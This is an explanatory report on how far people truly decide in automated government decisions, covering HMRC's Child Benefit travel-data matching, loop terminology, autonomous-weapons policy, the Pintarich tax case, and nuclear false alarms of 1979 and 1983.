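# Human judgement in high-consequence government decisions: where it must decide, and what makes it real

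## What does it mean for a human, and not a machine, to decide?

Governments use automated systems to help make decisions that can deprive people of their income, liberty or lives. Software flags benefit claims as possible fraud, scores defendants, suggests military targets and runs parts of infrastructure. Officials who introduce these systems usually promise that a human will make the final decision, and a good deal of law, engineering and military policy now depends on that promise.

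The promise that a human will decide can describe different arrangements. In decisive human judgement, an official examines a case and settles it on their own assessment, so a different assessment would have led to a different outcome. An official who gives a formal sign-off approves whatever the system has produced, and the approval is recorded whether or not anybody assessed the case. Both leave the same record, a name next to a decision, so telling them apart requires looking at how the decision was made.

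### One payment in five stages

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in the scheme came to £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. Some of that money goes to people who have left the country. In 2021 HMRC realised it could look for them by matching its claimant records against airline data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. It ran a pilot in 2024 and began its first full rollout in August 2025.

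By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people had their payments suspended, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the summary that the National Audit Office released with its report. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* had earlier put the number at more than 17,000 families. The auditors' figure is probably more reliable because it is later and comes from a full investigation.

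Imagine one claimant, a mother in Leeds who books a flight and never boards it. Her case goes through five stages.

1. Gathering data. HMRC takes her benefit record and her travel record. The travel record has a departure and no return. (Bookings that nobody used were among the faults that The Detail found in the real data.)
2. Classifying. A rule puts her in the group "absent from the UK for more than 12 weeks". In the pilot HMRC also made an early check of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. A current British wage is decent evidence that somebody still lives in Britain. HMRC dropped this check for the August rollout.
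3. Recommending. The classification becomes a proposed course of action: open an enquiry and suspend the payment. Other courses are possible, such as writing to her first.
4. Deciding. Somebody, or some piece of software, settles that the payment will stop.
5. Acting. The money stops, and a letter goes out asking her to prove that she is eligible.

A person could work at any of these stages. A clerk could check whether she boarded the plane, an analyst could ask whether 12 weeks is a sensible threshold, and a caseworker could choose between suspending the payment and telephoning her. But governments tend to promise a human at stage four, and that person starts from the results of the first three.

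Suppose a reviewer (the official who accepts or rejects a system's recommendation in a single case) sees a screen showing a departure 12 weeks ago, no return, and a button marked "suspend". Even a conscientious reviewer would press it, because suspending the payment is reasonable on those facts. The screen doesn't show the monthly wage from an employer in Leeds that would have changed the reviewer's mind, or offer the option of writing first. The software has decided the case by supplying the facts and the options, and the reviewer has only approved the result. This reviewer is invented, but HMRC did remove the wage check, and the auditors link its removal to much higher numbers of eligible people losing their payments.

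The order of the stages also matters. In the first rollout HMRC stopped payments without warning and heard from claimants afterwards, so the best evidence about each family reached officials after stage five. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026. After problems emerged in mid-October, it brought back the PAYE check, reinstated some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Since the relaunch in March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove eligibility before any suspension, so an official can at least weigh their evidence before acting.

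HMRC estimates that the first rollout of the matching still saved £60 million gross. That is well short of the £128 million it had first assumed for 2025-26, but it is a return of about 14 to 1, and the government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from such work. If HMRC's own figures are even roughly right, the programme could have afforded a wage check and a warning letter.

### In the loop and on the loop

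The usual terms for a human's place in a decision come from control engineering. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller works out a response, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor reads the result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

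In current usage, a human can be in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. An operator is the person who runs or supervises such a system in real time and may have to take over. An override is any human act that rejects, changes or stops what the system recommends or does.

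The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress, defines a "human in the loop" weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has selected. Some guided missiles meet this definition, although they steer themselves after someone fires them.

The terms are ambiguous in practice. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means all of driving, including switching the device on and steering, but on the loop if it means only the control of speed and distance. He finds the same ambiguity in the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. A pilot gives the formation a general instruction and the aircraft work out the rest. That pilot can be described as in the loop or on it,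 and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also complains that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, so it covers both a person who studies the evidence for an hour and one who clicks without reading.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop" because it confuses two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving them information, normally without expecting them to act. In an engineer's control loop, instructions flow back to the machine. Confusing the two makes a claim that somebody receives information sound like a claim that somebody is in charge. They also point out that most decision systems have no loop, since data comes in from many sources, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns to the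 start. They call the reassuring use of the phrase "humanwashing", on the model of greenwashing.

These criticisms seem right, but the terms do mark one real difference: what happens if the person does nothing. The mother in Leeds keeps her payment if that person is in the loop, but loses it if they are on the loop.

### Degrees of automation

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing how far to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The five stages above follow this scheme but split the third function into recommending and deciding, because a promise of a human decision is usually a promise that the system's recommendation will not settle the matter by itself.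 A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. HMRC's scheme, for example, could have had fully automatic matching and an entirely manual decision. The paper also stresses that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The reviewer's job, for instance, was once to investigate families and is now to check matches.

Endsley and Kiris published a simpler scale in 1995. The table uses a summary of it by MITRE, an American research organisation, and the right-hand column applies the scale to the benefit payment.

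| Level | Division of work | The benefit payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The human decides and acts | A caseworker reads claims and picks out the doubtful ones |
| Decision support | The system suggests; the human decides and acts | Software lists doubtful claims; a caseworker looks into each and stops the payment or leaves it |
| Consensual AI | The system decides and acts; the human concurs | Software proposes a suspension and carries it out when a caseworker agrees |
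| Monitored AI | The system decides and acts; the human can only veto | The payment stops on Friday unless a caseworker blocks it |
| Full automation | The system decides and acts | The payment stops |

Most of the civil systems in this field are called decision-support systems, meaning software that ranks, predicts or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. The same software, with the same button, can be used as "decision support" or as "consensual AI", depending on whether the caseworker looks into the claim before pressing the button.

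Automation bias pushes people from the first towards the second. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. A reviewer who sees the wage from Leeds but suspends the payment anyway, because the system flagged it, is following the recommendation despite contrary evidence. The label on the system does not show how common this is, but researchers have studied it in experiments.

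### Two phrases from weapons policy

Official language on human decision draws most on the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. One of its two main phrases comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The Department of Defense (2023) kept that phrase when it reissued the directive.

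The requirement is that a weapon be designed to leave room for human judgement. It leaves open how much judgement and at which stage, as American officials intended. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement in this sense can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

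The directive was less strict than many readers thought. Its 2012 text already allowed weapons with a human "on the loop", meaning supervising them, to select and engage targets other than people in order to defend a ship or a base against a sudden or massed attack. Yet Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* told the campaign's supporters that, under the directive, a human must always be "in-the-loop" when decisions are made about lethal force.

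The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British campaign group, in April 2013, and its origin was a quarrel with the British government. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". But in a doctrine note of 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described it as only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and as entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the group replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon, so "human control" without further definition could cover almost anything. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, with at least these elements:

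- Information: the operator and the planners know the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, and what the weapon will do there.
- Action: a human starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Two years later, Article 36 (2015) put the minimum more bluntly, saying that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer.

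*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and reports that many states welcomed it at a meeting in May 2014. It also notes that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, a government can claim meaningful control over a weapon system as a whole, through careful design and testing, even if nobody looks at any particular target. The analyst Paul Scharre observed that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. UNIDIR was not troubled by the phrase's vagueness, since the laws of war also leave terms such as "unnecessary suffering" undefined. That vagueness may be acceptable in a treaty, but it gives little help to an officer or auditor who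 has to say whether a given arrangement qualifies.

In practice, the two phrases differ on when a human must be involved. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement early, by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, whereas control over individual attacks requires somebody to attend to each one. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that several states have since pressed in UN talks for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while American delegates have held to the 2012 wording. DiNapoli thinks the American military already applies a standard of meaningful human control in scattered form, and that the gap is therefore smaller than it sounds.

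### The counterfactual test

An outsider can't tell from either phrase whether a person decided a given case. It is clearer to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the system's output had stayed the same and only the person's assessment had changed. A reviewer who suspended a payment made the decision if, had they seen the case differently, they would have refused and the refusal would have stood. They did not make it if a manager would have routinely restored the software's recommendation. An operator whose veto expires before they can read the alert does not decide either, even if every diagram of the system shows a human on the loop.

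The Leeds file is harder. Had the reviewer believed that the mother was still in Britain, the payment would have continued, so on a quick reading the reviewer passes. But nothing on the screen could have led them to believe it. The test therefore has to include whether an honest look at the case, with the information and time the person actually had, could have produced a different assessment. Here it could not. (What exactly a reviewer needs for this is a question of its own.)

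A reviewer who accepts all of a machine's hundred recommendations may still have decided every one, provided they would have rejected a bad one. A handful of overrides proves that reviewers could refuse in those cases, but not that anyone examined the rest. Override counts are therefore useful but weak evidence. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to combine them with observation of reviewers at work. In the meantime, they advise asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. It seems fair to expect them to provide that evidence, since the organisation that runs the system usually holds the records.

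The test must also be applied to a named person and a named decision. According to the auditors, HMRC made key decisions about the rollout without enough scrutiny and without formally assessing the risks, and Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) adds that staffing problems contributed to one of the programme's errors. The officials who dropped the PAYE check still pass the test, because if they had judged differently, many eligible families would probably have kept their money. But these officials decided how the process would work, without looking at any one family's case.

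## What reasons are there to keep a government decision in human hands?

The counterfactual test can show whether a person decided a case, but not why a person should. Human decisions take time and money. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, works with an agency that handles about 500,000 inspections of road haulage and bus companies a year. He told a conference that if people stay in the loop there, "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

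There are six main reasons to pay the price anyway:

- Nobody can undo the harm if the decision is wrong.
- The decision weighs values that no data settle.
- The case may be unlike anything in the system's training.
- The person affected has a claim to a hearing by someone who can understand them.
- Somebody must answer for the outcome.
- Officials who can refuse an unlawful order are a check on those who command.

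All six reasons face the objection that human officials often decide badly. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last, so tiredness probably explains less than those figures suggest. Prejudice is also harder to find in a person than in software, because an auditor can run software twice on the same file, changing only the claimant's race, but can't run the same test on a judge.

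So the fair comparison is between machines and real officials on an ordinary day. Some of the six reasons assume that people judge better than machines, so they no longer apply where machines judge at least as well. Others would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than people do.

### Irreversible harm

Rookard, in *Inherently Human Functions* (*Tulane Law Review*), would keep algorithms out of government functions where they could do people lasting harm that is difficult to remedy. No court can give a prisoner back five years, and nobody can compensate the dead, whereas HMRC could restart the Child Benefit payments it had wrongly stopped.

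But the permanence of a decision's effects is primarily a reason to want accuracy. If software makes fewer fatal mistakes than an officer, leaving the decision to the officer means more deaths. Inaction can also have permanent effects. A ship's crew who wait for a person to approve each missile interception may lose the ship.

The remaining argument is for using both software and a human reviewer. Suppose that software would wrongly recommend detention for 2 innocent people in every 100, and that a reviewer who looks at each file afresh would catch half of those mistakes. If detention requires both to agree, one innocent person is detained instead of two. This is true even if the reviewer, deciding alone, would have wrongly detained ten. But the reviewer will also release some people who should have been held, so requiring agreement makes sense only where wrongful detention is much the worse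 error.

The benefit of human review depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the software, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, reduces that benefit. A second look is still most valuable where errors are permanent, because software repeats its errors. One bad rule affected thousands of families before HMRC corrected it. This reason for human review therefore still applies when the software becomes more accurate, but it only supports letting a human veto a harmful act, not letting a human order one against the software's advice.

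### Questions of value

Some decisions depend on how much one thing matters compared with another. An officer planning an attack has to judge how many civilian deaths the military gain could justify. A benefits manager has to judge how many eligible families it is acceptable to cut off to stop one fraud. Data can help to estimate how many people would be killed or cut off, but not how much those harms should count against the gain. Calling a machine "more accurate" at such a decision assumes that somebody has already settled what the right answer is.

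A defender of automation can reply that society should settle these values once, in law, and let software apply them evenly. When officials weigh values case by case, they weigh them differently from one another, as the Miami judges presumably did. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* similarly argues that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions.

That is persuasive where a legislature can write the rule in advance, but often it can't or prefers not to. Australian law, for example, lets the tax authority forgive interest on a late payment where "special circumstances" make it "fair and reasonable". Parliament left the weighing to whoever handles the case because it could not list every circumstance. If software does the weighing, its designers fill in what Parliament left open, either directly or through the past decisions they train it on. Greater accuracy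 does not remove this reason for human judgement, but it does change where people are needed. They are needed to draft the rule when the rule is tight, and to decide the individual case when the standard is open.

### Unfamiliar cases

A machine-learning system learns from past examples, and its published error rate normally comes from similar cases, but wars and emergencies produce cases unlike those examples. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers read the scene from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter.

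Ramos's own experience counts against human judgement. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he had radio intercepts, his snipers' reports and confirmation from a machine-gun team, all pointing to the same conclusion. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that a system for combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. In the Cold War, some officers rightly distrusted false nuclear alarms that made no sense. Anecdotes like these cannot establish whether humans or machines make better decisions overall.

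Ramos holds that AI "structurally" cannot replace a human in close combat. That is a strong claim about a technology that keeps changing, and if machines come to handle unusual cases better than people do, this reason disappears. It is hard to know when that has happened, because testers can only include situations that somebody thought of, and a high average score on those is weak evidence about how a machine will handle others.

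### A hearing

People about to lose their income or liberty have a claim to put their case to somebody who can understand it. One reason is that they may know facts the government doesn't. Only the mother in Leeds, for example, knew that she had never boarded her flight. This reason alone doesn't require a human listener, because a chatbot could collect the same fact at any hour.

The other reason is respect. A human decision-maker knows what it is like to be short of rent, can feel shame at treating someone badly, and may have to explain the decision to that person face to face. Pasquale (2018) makes a related argument about legal language in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*. He regards its flexibility and subtlety as a precondition of a just and accountable society, and thinks a legal profession that respects those qualities keeps people, not machines, in charge.

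In practice, however, officials often listen badly. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* concedes that automated government might be less empathic, but warns against overstating how empathic government is now. Many claimants would surely prefer a prompt, correct decision from a computer to a kind one from an official that is late and wrong.

If a hearing is for the benefit of the person affected, that person should be free to waive it, and nobody needs a hearing to receive a payment. A government could let software approve claims and send proposed refusals to an official who will listen to the claimant. Even if the software were more accurate than the official, a person facing refusal would still have a claim to a hearing unless they waived it. This reason for human judgement does not apply to air strikes, because the target would not get a hearing from a human either.

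### Somebody to answer for it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. The manufacturer is responsible for defects, and the operator for misuse. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour changes in ways that neither can fully predict. It then seems unfair to blame either of them for what the machine does, but intolerable that nobody is responsible.

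In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war by asking who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

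The gap is probably narrower than he thought. Employers are already legally responsible for staff whose actions they cannot fully predict, and a legislature could make a ministry or a manufacturer pay for a machine's errors regardless of fault. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable is also to blame for releasing it.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a case in which an American court had little trouble deciding who was responsible for cancelling research grants with the help of ChatGPT. In 2025 two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and terminated more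 than 1,400 grants. The government argued in court that the exchange had only provided context. The judge took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it in May 2026, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

A more common danger may be that blame falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even when they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

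An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who could easily become one, though it does not use the term. At 2.47 a.m. an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander will answer for the result under Australian law, but did not build or review the software and cannot fully audit it. The article ends with a reminder that officers can say no, but someone who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one has little basis for refusing.

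The few people an accurate system harms still deserve an explanation. But the person who answers for the system need not be the one who decides each case. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer writing in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, wants someone with the power to suspend a system to accept responsibility when it fails. A senior official who chose the software and can switch it off fits that description better than a reviewer who has a minute and a half for each case. Adding a powerless reviewer makes matters worse because it gives people someone else to blame.

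### The power to refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse an order that software would carry out at once. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, and a federal court later held the dismissal illegal. The refusals did not stop Nixon, but they made the order public and politically damaging, and within weeks there was a new prosecutor.

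International law relies on the same capacity. Under the principles drawn from the Nuremberg trials, a superior's order does not excuse a crime if the subordinate had a real moral choice. That rule cannot apply where there is no subordinate.

In civilian government, *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers* argues that automation concentrates power in agency heads. Because agency heads largely determine how the software behaves, they can pursue their agenda alone, sideline the civil service and restrict public participation. The humanities grants fit this account, because reading 1,400 files by hand would have taken many officials, any of whom might have objected to cancelling a film's grant because the film concerned the civil rights of Black Americans.

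Sceptics can also point to history. Most subordinates obey, and people, not machines, carried out the worst atrocities of the last century. Officials also refuse lawful orders, as when a county clerk in Kentucky stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 because the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A programmer could build legal limits into software, which would apply them even when an official might be too afraid to.

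One reason to keep a decision in human hands is that whoever commands an automated system can order its limits removed, and only a few engineers would have to agree. This reason does not depend on how accurate people are, and it grows stronger as machines improve, because a reliable machine would carry out an unlawful order reliably. It applies mainly where a government could use a function against its own people or to start a war. It calls for several people who understand what they are being asked to do, because one person at a screen is a weak safeguard.

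### Work reserved for federal employees

The United States already has a doctrine reserving some work for government staff, though its drafters had contractors in mind. The *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998* (the FAIR Act) defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers discretion in applying federal authority, value judgements made for the government, and decisions that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. It normally excludes gathering information and giving advice.

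In 2011 the White House's procurement office told agencies how to apply this, in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). Work is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests:

- Nature. The work exercises the sovereign power of the state, as arresting or sentencing someone does. The amount of discretion involved makes no difference.
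- Discretion. The work commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, and existing guidance does not both limit the choice and subject it to meaningful oversight.

The letter's examples include combat, command of military forces, control of prosecutions and the selection of people for federal jobs. Collecting certain fees and fines is exempt if the amount is fixed in advance or easy to calculate.

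One passage about contractors could also apply to software. A contractor may recommend and draft, but its work must not be so extensive, or so close to the finished product, as to "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. An official's final approval is not enough to prevent this. The agency also needs enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently, and it should consider whether time pressure will restrict their power to approve or reject. A review in which the official sees only a departure date and a "suspend" button would not meet that standard.

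It is doubtful whether the doctrine legally applies to software. On a literal reading it does, since a program is not a federal employee. But the letter governs contracts for services, and an agency that buys a program for an employee to use can reply that the employee performs the function. When the government buys AI from outside suppliers, it mostly does so under the rules for commercial goods, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

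Agencies have taken different approaches. In one invitation to bid, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, the agency applied the doctrine to software and promised not to delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool. The federal personnel office was more relaxed about hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), it advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably needs no additional risk management. Yet interviewing and selecting applicants are on the 2011 list. The two positions are compatible if the software only advises, and under the passage on preemption, agencies should find out whether it does.

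A second article on Notice & Comment describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool's advice becomes an agency's decision. An understaffed official reads the tool's fifty-page report on competing bids, finds no apparent errors and adopts it as the agency's choice. Smalley (2026), in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, reports a real lawsuit alleging that the US Army awarded a $450 million contract based on an AI hallucination. Smalley works for a company that sells AI to the military, and the claim was still only an allegation when he wrote.

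The doctrine is also hard to apply and harder to enforce. In 2019 the US health department was testing a neural network to identify inherently governmental work, and its chief information officer put the accuracy at 86%, according to Route Fifty's *AI makes the call on inherently governmental functions* (2019). The policy letter gives nobody a right to sue. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that a court ruling that a function is inherently governmental under a constitutional test would not necessarily stop the executive from contracting it out.

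Rookard concludes that software needs a separate category, "inherently human functions", with a right for injured people to sue. He reads the existing doctrine's history as a response to worries that outsourcing would weaken the government's independence, accountability and capacity, and he argues that automation threatens all three. That seems right, though the doctrine's purposes carry over to software much better than its wording does. The government could change the wording now, because it is rewriting its procurement rules and released the first twelve proposals in June 2026, according to ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

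### A letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a decision needs human thought. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. Accountants Daily reported that the software did not let the officer customise the text. The officer did not read the resulting letter before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

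In May 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in the letter and could not decide it again.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one. But the majority held that a decision generally consists of a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. The letter was therefore an outward act with no conclusion behind it. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

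Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, including Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme then in operation, and one Australian statute expressly let a computer's decision stand as the agency's own. He thought that letting officials disown a letter because it did not match their private thoughts would undermine administrative law. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this because officials now depend so heavily on automated systems.

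This case shows that a legal requirement of human thought does not always protect people from machines. The requirement let the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter, and the taxpayer bore the cost of the officer's inattention. A senior tax official called the office's refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", and a journal article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from that remark. The same requirement could help a citizen who faces an automated demand for money, by letting them argue that nobody decided to make it. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because the majority treated its formula as a general one that may not fit every issue. A legislature that wants human judgement to protect people would do better to write that an adverse decision has no effect unless an official has considered the case.

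### The six reasons applied

The tax office's letter combined calculating interest, which is arithmetic, with deciding whether to forgive it, which takes judgement. These tasks need different treatment, so the table is organised by function. The ratings are for a machine that is more accurate than officials on average. A reason rated "strong" would still count heavily against leaving a case to that machine.

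Air traffic control is the hardest case to judge. A collision is as irreversible as a missile strike, but rules on the distance between aircraft settle most questions of value in advance, and pilots don't need a hearing before being told to climb. The 2011 list of inherently governmental functions does not include air traffic control, and in Canada a private company does the work. The case for a human controller rests largely on the need to handle unforeseen emergencies, and better machines could weaken that case.

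| Function | Irreversible harm | Values | Unfamiliar cases | Hearing | Somebody to answer | Power to refuse | Where the decision belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Strong | Strong | Strong: almost no real cases to learn from | None | Strong | Strong | With people, for every launch |
| Targeting | Strong | Strong where civilians are at risk | Strong on land, weaker at sea | None | Strong | Strong | With a person who can assess the attack; defence against missiles may need approval in advance |
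| Detention | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | With a person, after a hearing |
| Benefit termination | Partial: money can be repaid, an eviction often can't be reversed | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial: matters most for mass cut-offs | With a person before payment stops; software can approve claims |
| Air traffic control | Strong | Weak | Strong in emergencies | None | Strong, for the system as a whole | Weak | With whichever proves safer, and a person for emergencies |
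| Tax arithmetic | Weak | None once the rule is fixed | Weak | Only if the taxpayer disputes it | Partial | Weak | With software, and a person on appeal |

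## How are decisions on nuclear launch and going to war kept with people?

Almost every government that has spoken on the subject agrees that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States that person is the president, who may have only a few minutes to decide and must rely on what sensors, software and officers report. Leaders deciding whether to go to war usually have days or weeks, but governments have promised much less about AI's role in that decision.

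### From warning to launch

A land-based missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take less than half that. The American response has five steps.

1. Sensing. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines within about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later.
2. Assessment. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, compare the readings and report how confident they are that the attack is real.
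3. Advice. Commanders join the president on a conference call and describe the possible responses, which planners have prepared in advance.
4. Decision. The president chooses a response, or none, and confirms their identity with a code. Nobody else has to agree.
5. Execution. The Pentagon sends a coded order, and launch crews check it and fire. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

By most public estimates, the president would have at most ten minutes for the fourth step. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". This deadline is partly a policy choice, because it applies mainly if the president wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president could still retaliate after waiting to see whether the warning was true.

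AI could be used at every step of a nuclear launch except the president's decision. It could detect missile launches in satellite data, estimate whether an attack is real, match weapons to targets, or reroute orders around damaged communication links. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of papers on AI and the decision to use force, also consider giving AI the launch decision. They find very little interest in this anywhere, although in principle it could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, but it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

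### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, test data simulating a massive Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system and appeared as a real attack on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

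A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm in June 1980. That was probably when an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m., and he was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Many accounts place this call during the 1979 false alarm, but that one came in mid-morning, Washington time.

In the second case, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles,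 he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

Petrov's reasoning is good evidence for keeping people involved. He asked whether the reported attack made sense as an attack, which the system was not designed to do. But his job was to report, and he had no authority to launch anything. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have required confirmation from several other sources. By the counterfactual test, Petrov decided what his superiors heard, but nobody can know whether he also prevented a war.

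The 1979 alarm is weaker evidence for human judgement, because the officers resolved it by comparing two sets of readings, which software could have done faster. We can't learn from either case how often officers would recognise a real attack, because none has ever come, and an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time so far.

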